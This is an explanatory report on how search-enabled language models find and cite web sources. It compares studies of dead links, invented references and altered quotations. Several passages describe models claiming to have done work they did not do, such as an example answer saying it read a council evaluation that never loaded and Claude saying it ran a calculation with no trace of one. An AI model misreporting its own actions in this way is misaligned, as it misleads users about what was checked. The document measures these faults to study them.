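# How reliably language models find and report web information, compared with people

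## What happens between a question and a sourced answer, and what counts as fabrication?

Search-augmented language models are AI systems that can search the web before answering a question. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots do this at least some of the time, and those answers include links and often quotations. A *deep research agent* is a search-augmented model that runs many searches in a row and writes a long report with citations. A link is evidence only if the page exists and supports the sentence it follows, and a quotation is evidence only if its words appear in the source. Readers tend to treat the links as evidence, but a model can fail any of these conditions while meeting the others. Knowing what text is in the model's input at each step helps explain how.

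### How a model writes

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. It calculates how likely each possible token is to follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "Mary had a little", which is likely to be followed by "lamb". Often several continuations are plausible. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model chooses partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

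A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training. For most texts, they store learned patterns rather than a page the model can consult. OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of the texts it learned from, but the company also removes duplicates from its training data to lower the risk that a model will repeat them, which suggests that models can sometimes reproduce a text. A model generates web addresses and authors' names the same way it generates any other words, so one trained on thousands of newspaper addresses can compose a plausible address for an article that nobody wrote.

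A language model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The rhyme word "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

As in a school exam, a model can answer *closed-book*, from memory alone, or *open-book*, with the source at hand. A source is at hand when its text is in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account as it writes. The window holds the user's question, any instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation and whatever the search tools have returned.

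### The search-and-answer loop

The model first either searches the web or answers directly. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for software developers, Claude is meant to search for recent events, prices and other changeable information, and to answer from memory on established facts. Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The developer's instructions explain part of such gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

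When a model writes its first search query, it has no sources yet, so it draws on the conversation and its memory. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users and found that almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words, compared with two to four for a typical human query. Later queries reused terms from earlier results and were more specific about dates, places and names. ChatGPT averaged about three queries per prompt, and Grok averaged between four and five.

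The search engine then returns a short list, from about five links per query on DeepSeek to about fourteen on ChatGPT. Each result has an address, a title and some text from the page. This is the first time the model has a source's own words in its window, and it may not have many of them. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write a small program that filters the results before they reach the window. The program saves money by discarding irrelevant text, but the model has to write it before reading what it will discard.

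Next the model may open some of the pages. OpenAI provides one action for opening a page and another for searching within it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the guide to Claude's page reader, warns that the tool cuts off text beyond a set limit, may return an older saved copy, and cannot handle pages that need JavaScript. If a page fails to load, the model gets an error code instead of the text. An independent tester who runs the site Agent Ecosystem Testing set no limit and still got a page that stopped mid-word after 20,696 characters. In the site's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a long tutorial came back as little more than its title and a preview notice, though Claude recognised that the rest was missing. These are one person's trials, but they fit the limits that Anthropic describes.

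Finally, the model writes the answer, and the system attaches links to parts of it. Google marks the first and last character of the text each link belongs to. Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the cited page to each citation. The company does not bill that excerpt as model output, so software probably copies it directly from the page. But the model writes any words inside quotation marks in the answer token by token, like the rest of the text.

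A quick lookup may go through this loop once, while a deep research agent goes through it many times. For quick lookups, Microsoft offers a mode that skips planning, passes the user's question straight to the search tool and bases the answer on the top results.

The model therefore writes its answer with the retrieved pages available, at least those that loaded. It can still draw on memory, however, and the finished text doesn't show which sentences came from where. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked them with a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. The link directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For other claims, the support came from another link in the same answer, or from a page that the search returned but the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved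 page. Some of those may be false alarms, if a page had changed or wouldn't load for the researchers, but the unsupported claims also scored lowest for factual correctness. ChatGPT's unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for those supported by the adjacent link.

The same study compared open-book and closed-book answers directly by switching search off for the prompts on which each model had chosen to search. GPT-5.3-chat's factual score fell from 3.50 to 2.81, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. I would not rely much on the second result, because the judge came within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now recommends for questions that need several sources, is newer than any model in the comparison.

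### From a press release to a bad answer

Consider an invented press release from an invented town:

> The Port Ellery Transit Authority said on Tuesday that passengers made 48,000 trips on its night buses between July and December, up from 43,000 in the same months a year earlier. In July, the authority cut the night fare to one dollar and added two routes. "We think the lower fare helped, but we can't yet separate it from the new routes," said Ruth Pell, the authority's director. Martin Oakes, who heads the drivers' union, said, "The buses are fuller and our members are exhausted." The authority will decide in June whether to keep the fare.

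Suppose also that a faulty counter on one route counted some passengers twice, and that the true figure was 45,000. Nobody at the authority has noticed. A user asks a search-augmented model whether the one-dollar fare worked. The model finds and opens the release. It also tries to open an evaluation by the city council, but gets an error code. It then writes these ten sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Link attached | What is wrong with it |
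|---|---|---|
| The authority cut the night fare to one dollar in July. | Release | Nothing |
| Passengers made 48,000 night trips between July and December. | Release | Faithful report of a wrong figure |
| The one-dollar fare raised night ridership by 12%. | Release | Overstated summary |
| "The lower fare clearly helped," said Ruth Pell, the director. | Release | Altered quotation |
| Pell added: "The buses are fuller and our members are exhausted." | Release | Quotation given to the wrong speaker |
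| Crime at night bus stops fell over the same months. | Release | Unsupported claim |
| Denby and Krol found a similar rise in *Cheap Fares After Dark* (2023). | None | Reference that does not exist |
| The authority lists its current fares online. | Fares page | Dead link |
| The city council's evaluation, which I read in full, agrees. | None | Claim to have read a page that never loaded |
| The authority will decide in June whether to keep the fare. | Release | Nothing |

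*Fabrication* means presenting something as found in a source when it was not, or as done when it was not. The word describes the text, whatever the intent behind it. Denby and Krol's study and the reading of the council's evaluation are both clear cases.

A dead link may point to a page that has gone offline or to one that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) check dead links against the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy, the address once worked, and they call it a *stale URL*. If it holds none, the address probably never existed, and they call it a *hallucinated URL*. Only hallucinated URLs count as fabrication. This test will mislabel a real page as hallucinated if the page goes offline and the archive never saved it.

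The altered quotation is based on a real sentence by Pell about the fare, but the model dropped "We think" and added "clearly", which turns a guess into a finding. An *altered quotation* is text in quotation marks that departs from the source's wording by more than punctuation and marked cuts. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of real chatbot errors from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, separates altered quotations from wholly invented ones. In one altered quotation, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war" when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." In an invented one, Gemini put in quotation marks a description of Viktor Orbán as Putin's bridgehead in the EU that appears nowhere in the page it cited. ChatGPT also attributed a remark to Volodymyr Zelensky that his economy minister had made, although the cited article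 named the right speaker. A check that only searches the page for the quoted words would miss this misattribution.

An *unsupported claim* is a statement that the cited page does not back up, whether or not the statement is true. The sentence about crime is a fabricated finding if the model made it up. If the model instead found the claim on another page and attached the wrong link, the claim is still unsupported but not fabricated. The overstated summary uses the release's own numbers (48,000 is about 12% more than 43,000), but it attributes the rise to the fare, which Pell expressly declined to do. In a real example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu for "the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone.

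A claim to have done something is the hardest of these to check from outside, because a reader sees only the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes said it had run a calculation, but they looked inside the model and found no trace of one. The check is easier for web research if someone keeps a log of which pages loaded.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

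The figure of 48,000 trips is wrong, but the model did not fabricate it, because the figure appears in the release. *Faithfulness* is agreement between a text and the source it reports, while *accuracy* is agreement between a text and the facts. The model's sentence is faithful but inaccurate because it repeats the authority's mistake.

A sentence can also be accurate but unfaithful to its source. If the model had known the true figure and written "45,000" with a link to the release, a reader who followed the link would have found a different number. Naming the source in the sentence helps. "The authority reported 48,000 trips" is both faithful and accurate, because the authority did report that number.

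An answer can represent its source correctly and still be wrong. When a Canadian evaluator asked Copilot what NATO does, it said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the 2023 news story it cited, but Sweden joined in 2024. ChatGPT's statement in May 2025 that Francis was still pope was both false and unfaithful to its source, which reported his death and named his successor.

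Writers on AI often use "hallucination" for all of this. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting such errors, applies the word to credible-looking output that is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the text supplied. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) splits it into factuality and faithfulness hallucination, and *HalluScan* (2026) adds a third category for ignored instructions. Factuality and faithfulness need different checks. Comparing an answer with its source tests faithfulness, but it won't reveal that the source itself is wrong, for example because a passenger counter was faulty.

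### What to count

Even with the error types settled, the error rate for the same answer varies widely depending on what is counted. Checking the ten sentences about Port Ellery against their sources finds a fault in seven, so the error rate by claim is 70%. Eight sentences carry a link, and the linked page supports three of them, so the *support rate*, the share of claim-and-citation pairs in which the cited page supports the claim, is 38%. If the dead link is left out because nobody can read the page, the support rate is three in seven, or 43%. One of the two web addresses is dead, so the error rate by address is 50%. The error rate by answer is 100%, because the only answer checked contains errors.

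The fewer bad claims a flawed answer contains, the wider the gap between its error rate by claim and by answer. If one claim in ten is wrong, the rate is 10% by claim and 100% by answer. If each claim goes wrong independently with probability *p*, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that probability is 40% for ten claims and 87% for forty. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, but long reports will still look worse than short replies when errors are counted by answer, even if the sentences in both are equally reliable.

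Published figures differ in what they count. In a BBC study of February 2025, as Nieman Lab reported, 51% of answers from four chatbots had significant issues of some kind, while 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The EBU's larger follow-up, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and found issues that could materially mislead a reader in 45% of answers. These issues include missing context and poor choice of sources, so the figure is not the chance that a given sentence is false.

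## How often do the links and references a model gives not exist?

Models answering closed-book made up many references from the start. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up the references. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of them and GPT-4 had made up 18%. As Rao and colleagues recount, the invented articles always named real journals and included a link more often than the real ones did (18% against 5%).

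Later models still invent references when they work from memory. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for reference lists in 40 areas of computer science and looked for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. About half of the 332,000 references matched no real title closely enough to count as valid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

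The models did best on famous and older work. References dated 2000 failed 28% of the time and those dated 2025 failed 99% of the time, probably because the models' training data included few or no papers from that year. The test was also harsher than ordinary use, because Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references in each prompt, whether or not the model could produce that many real ones. Turning on an online search setting in some runs made no consistent difference. But the researchers used the models through an intermediary service and warn that the setting may not have started the vendors' own search tools, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of search.

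### What search changes

Early chatbots that could search the web still gave many dead links. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 linked to an error page for 154 of its 200 queries.

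Rao and colleagues published a more detailed measurement in April 2026. They took answers that ten systems had given to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and used software to request every web address in them. If a site returned an error or didn't respond, they used the Wayback Machine to classify the address as stale or hallucinated. They made an exception for error code 403, which means the site refused the request, because many academic publishers block all automated visitors.

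| System | Addresses | Not working | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
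| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, and the archive test labelled between 3% and 13% as hallucinated. The paper reports 53,090 addresses, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes addresses from some of the 13 other systems in the same collection of answers, which the researchers excluded from their analysis.

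The two deep research agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that one agent and doesn't show that deep research makes models invent more addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may only be allowed to cite pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either system to check.

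Gemini's agent also gave more addresses per question, about 113 compared with about 41 for OpenAI's. At the measured rates, a typical Gemini report would contain about 15 hallucinated addresses, and a typical OpenAI report one or two.

Four OpenAI search models gave about 109 dead links between them, but no stale ones, meaning links to pages that used to work. Search engines still list some pages that have gone offline, so a model that copies addresses from search results should pass on a few stale links. Rao and colleagues take the absence of any as a sign that these four models wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given the number of dead links.

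However, a model writing from memory should also produce some stale links, because some of the pages it learned from have disappeared. Finding none among 109 is surprising under either explanation. A technical fault could produce the same pattern. For example, if a search tool adds a tracking code to the end of each address, the archive may hold the page but have no record of that exact address. Memory remains a plausible explanation for the four models, but the absence of stale links doesn't confirm it or rule it out.

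The second part of the study covered 168,021 web addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave in answer to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the addresses did not work. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine it was 10.8% overall, but 17.4% for Claude and 5.3% for Gemini.

These figures measure something different from those in the first part, because Rao and colleagues collected the addresses from the search tools' records of the pages they found, not from the text of the answers. A dead address in such a record is more likely to be an outdated search result than one the model invented. The differences between fields therefore mostly show where search results go out of date or where sites block software. The paper gives no hallucination rates for this part.

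### Does a missing archive copy mean an invented page?

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the archive can make real pages look invented. They still describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, mainly because they did not count addresses that returned code 403.

The September 2026 study of chatbot searches by Amani and colleagues provides a test of the method. They applied a similar archive check to links in conversations that users had donated, and they knew which links the search engine had returned. A search engine can return an outdated address, but it is very unlikely to return one that a language model made up, so a check that worked well should label almost none of these links as hallucinated. Among the links that ChatGPT cited from its search results, the check labelled 2.0% as hallucinated. The rate was only 0.97% for links that did not come from the search results,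 which ChatGPT had presumably written from memory.

The same data roughly show how often the archive misses a real page. ChatGPT cited 5,756 pages from its search results that had since gone offline, and the archive had no copy of 3,190 (55%) of them. In the April study, the archive had no copy of 35% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent and 38% of those from the two Claude models. Both shares are below 55%, so gaps in the archive could explain all of the missing copies, and these three systems may not have invented any addresses.

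For Gemini's deep research agent, the archive had no copy of 72% of the dead links, which is more than gaps in the archive alone would explain. If the archive lacked copies of real pages at the rate seen for ChatGPT, about 7% of the agent's addresses were invented, roughly half the published 13.3%. This estimate is crude because the two studies used different questions and counted different error codes, and the archive may cover some kinds of site much better than others.

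Other errors could make the published rates too low. To check whether addresses that returned code 403 were real, Rao and colleagues reopened 383 of them in an ordinary browser and reported that 99.7% were "not dead". But only 16% showed the page, while 84% led to a paywall or a block. A block shows that the site is running, but it may appear for any address on the site, including one that a model made up, so invented links to academic publishers could go uncounted. Because there are errors in both directions, the published rates are better read as estimates than as lower bounds.

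### Links in more recent chatbots

Amani and colleagues found far fewer suspicious links than the April study did. In the donated conversations, the archive check labelled between 0.3% and 2% of cited addresses as hallucinated, depending on the platform. The researchers also sent 1,000 prompts to newer models directly. The check flagged 1 of the 534 addresses that GPT-5.3-chat cited, 6 of 4,406 from Grok-4.3 and 121 of 6,790 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of Claude's flagged links came from its search results, so most of them are probably false alarms.

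ChatGPT cited 168,510 addresses in the donated conversations, and 8,930 of them did not come from its search results. The check flagged 87 of those as invented, which is 0.05% of all the addresses cited, assuming that none of the addresses from search results were invented. Another 845 gave no clear result, for instance because a site blocked the software, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

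The links ChatGPT gives from memory also tend to be easy to get right. Most often they lead to Wikipedia, where an article's address follows directly from its title. That probably explains why so few of them fail.

Newer versions of ChatGPT take a larger share of the addresses they cite from their search results. The share was 92.7% for GPT-4o, 98.5% for GPT-5 and 99.9% for GPT-5.2, although it was lower for smaller models such as GPT-5 mini (91.6%). The newer models also chose from a larger pool of pages. GPT-4o cited 17.5% of the pages its searches returned, and GPT-5.2 cited 7.8%. Over the same period, users' prompts increasingly triggered searches on all four platforms in the study, so a growing share of answers came with retrieved links.

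The two studies' results may differ partly because they counted different things as links. Rao and colleagues searched the text of each answer for anything that looked like a web address. Amani and colleagues used the citations listed in the chatbots' own records, and software may have attached many of those. A model has more chances to make a mistake when it writes an address itself, and a long report may contain many such addresses. The low rates for chatbots therefore may not apply to deep research agents, which the September study did not test. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

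Dead links are also among the easier faults to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of links in the models' answers that were confirmed dead fell below 1%.

### Real papers with wrong details

A reference can name a real paper but give incorrect details about it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. They gave the models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors.

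The researchers chose three groups of papers: highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, little-cited ones from 2015 to 2025, and recent ones from 2025 and 2026.

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91% | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Year | 88% | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 88% | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| Volume | 83% | 90% | 83% | 57% |
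| Title | 81% | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| Pages | 78% | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| DOI | 76% | 90% | 73% | 52% |
| Issue number | 72% | 74% | 72% | 59% |

A DOI is a permanent identifier that links to the paper online, so a wrong one can lead to an error page or a different paper. Many of the title errors were small differences in formatting. The author score is generous because it required only the first author's surname. When the researchers required every author's surname, accuracy fell to 80%, mostly because models left out co-authors or names appeared in a different form.

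Most of the errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, copied 1.0% from another paper and filled in 1.8% with information that had no identifiable source. Only the last group is fabrication in the sense used here. The study can't show how often models invent whole papers, because every prompt named a real one.

Models were less accurate on unfamiliar papers even when they searched. They searched for more than 97% of the recent papers but got only 65% of the citation fields right, compared with 93% for highly cited papers. On the recent papers, Gemini got 83% right, GPT-5 57%, and Claude 55%. The search tools don't show whether a model failed to find the right details or found them and wrote something else.

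The researchers then looked up each paper in bibliographic databases and asked the models to correct their entries against the official record. The share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. A model that gets an address or title right may therefore still need a database to get the other details right.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to remove an invented reference before a paper appears. They catch many, but a growing number get through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before review.

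The researchers searched for each title in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT existed, because people misspell titles and cite obscure reports, so they measured how far the share without a match had risen above its earlier level. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If those trends continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

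That total is a statistical estimate, and nobody has confirmed that each reference was invented. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise it. Some evidence suggests that language models are the main cause. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, and so did subfields with more AI writing.

Counting individually identified cases gives a much lower figure. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of tools for finding such references, summarises a study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 2.5 million papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

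By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Both methods show a steep rise, though they probably err in opposite directions, since counting only clear cases misses doubtful ones and a statistical excess wrongly includes some real works.

Smaller studies that checked references by hand found a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues ran software over 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and 16 assistants spent about a month reviewing the 2,530 references it flagged. They confirmed 739 as invalid: 603 could not be traced, and 136 were real works with wrong details. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated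 references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Even without AI, people cite works that don't exist. In the conference figures, the rate was already close to 0.9% before chatbots were common. One incorrect title appeared in 16 papers, and Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. Researchers presumably copied the reference from there, or from one another, without checking it against the paper.

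Bad references are hard to spot because most affected papers contain only a few among many good ones. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of the 30 reviewers who responded said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

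Invented references that get published also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Someone who searches for an invented title may now find it listed, along with papers that cite it.

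## When a model puts words in quotation marks, are they the source's words?

A model can cite a real source, get every detail of the reference right, and still misquote it. A quotation has to be more exact than a paraphrase. "The director of the Port Ellery authority thought the lower fare had helped, but wasn't sure" is a fair paraphrase of what Ruth Pell said in the invented press release, although she never used those words. A quotation has to keep her words, in her order, and name her as the speaker. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* notes that readers expect much more exactness from a quotation, and that attributing words to someone who didn't say them can have legal consequences.

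Quotations should also be the easiest part of an answer to check, because a reader can search the source page for the exact words, while people can disagree about whether a paraphrase is fair.

### Why a model can misquote a page it has in view

A person who quotes a web page usually copies and pastes, but a language model normally writes the quotation one token at a time, like the rest of its answer. Having the page in the context window makes the page's words very likely at each step but doesn't guarantee them. Another word may be almost as likely because it is more common in that kind of sentence. Once the model has written a different word, it continues from that word, which can take the quotation further from the original.

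A longer quotation is more likely to contain an error, just as an answer with more claims is. If a model copies each word correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reproduce a 20-word quotation exactly 82% of the time and a 40-word one 67% of the time. At 99.9% per word, those figures rise to 98% and 96%.

When ChatGPT misquoted Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war", it may have replaced his words with a more likely wording that was common in the news. Several outlets had written that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian journalist who checked the answer thought the mistake probably came from their reports. Nobody looked inside the model to confirm this.

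Some systems avoid misquotation by having the model mark a passage in the source and having ordinary software copy it exactly. Most of the chatbot quotations that people have tested were not produced this way.

### What 271 journalists found in 2025

The October 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC provides the most detailed evidence on quotations in chatbots' answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", came from real searches by audiences. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

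Counting smaller issues as well as significant ones raises the share of flawed answers from 45% to 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of that gap came from sourcing. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited an outlet in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

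Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The breakdown below is based on the number of answers with each rating, which the study gives in its appendix.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% | 3% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% | 2% |
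| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% | 4% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% | 10% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% | 5% |

If smaller problems are included, 40% of the answers with quotations had something wrong with them. The 12% is a share of answers, so it is not comparable with the 13% in the BBC's earlier study, which counted individual quotations. Copilot's rate may be low partly because it wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT and Perplexity and quoted less often than any of the others, which probably gave it fewer chances to misquote within an answer.

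Perplexity both invented and altered quotations in an answer on 29 May 2025. The BBC had asked it why refuse collectors in Birmingham, England, went on strike. Perplexity wrote that their union, Unite, had called the council's plans an "assault on wages and working conditions". It also quoted a council spokesperson as saying that the council had "taken measures to support" the affected employees. The BBC found neither quotation in the cited articles or anywhere else.

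The third quotation, attributed to Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, was based on something she had really said. Perplexity kept her figure of £8,000 but changed most of the words around it.

| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

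This would be passable as a paraphrase, but as a quotation it replaces a union leader's angry language with more bureaucratic wording. It also changes her complaint slightly, because "mitigation" could mean anything that softens the cuts, while "compensation" suggests money. Perplexity printed the altered quotation and the invented one attributed to the council under the heading "Key Quotes".

Altering a few words can also change the meaning much more. In an answer about Turkey's bid to join the EU, Perplexity gave a quotation that ended by saying the membership criteria "remain unmet". The European Parliament had actually said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The change turned a statement of the EU's position into a judgement on Turkey's progress. Perplexity also didn't say who it was quoting, although the article it cited named the Parliament.

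In the same study, ChatGPT quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", but his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said this.

The way a model describes the person it quotes can also mislead. Asked why Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. In another answer to the same question, it copied a source's exact words without quotation marks. The American broadcaster NPR, which checked that answer, said this could count as plagiarism.

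### How far to trust the figures

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the BBC's results from the two rounds. Significant issues appeared in 51% of 362 answers in the first round and 37% of 237 in the second. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the test also changed. The broadcasters had to agree on the questions well in advance, so the second round probably had fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly. But it also switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants, which might have made the improvement look smaller than it was.

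Accuracy improved less, with the share of answers that had significant accuracy issues falling from 31% to 25%. Much of that drop came from Gemini, whose share fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, did not improve on accuracy. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations.

The journalists often rated answers that drew on their own employers' work. This helped them spot errors, and 87 of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems misquoted material from the broadcaster doing the rating. But the broadcasters have a stake in the result. In their report, they ask for more control over how AI companies use their work and for regulators to act, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among the media companies suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one over another, but not from rating all four harshly.

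Each broadcaster's team then reviewed the significant issues its journalists had reported. This review would remove some false alarms but was less likely to catch errors the journalists had missed. Some journalists said checking a single answer could take several hours.

Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' software let it in for the test. Each prompt also began with an instruction that ordinary users rarely write, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". The EBU suspects that this instruction prompted some of Gemini's false credits, because Gemini would name the requested outlet without linking to it. Ordinary users might therefore see fewer errors of that kind.

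Journalists misquote people too, but nobody gave the same 30 questions to journalists or ordinary readers, so we don't know whether either group would have done better. The results are also old for this field, since ChatGPT's free users were already on GPT-5 when the report came out. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no later round seems to have appeared.

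### Newer models quote better when they are told to copy

The best test of exact quoting in 2026 came from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and did not involve web search. It gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections from four American medical guidelines. The models were told to follow each medical claim with a short quotation copied word for word. Software then looked for each quotation in the section it was attributed to, ignoring small formatting differences and allowing marked cuts. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

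| Model | Quotations | Found in the source | Claims fully supported by genuine quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 100% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 99% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 715 | 99% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 97% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 713 | 79% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 69% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 66% | 13% |

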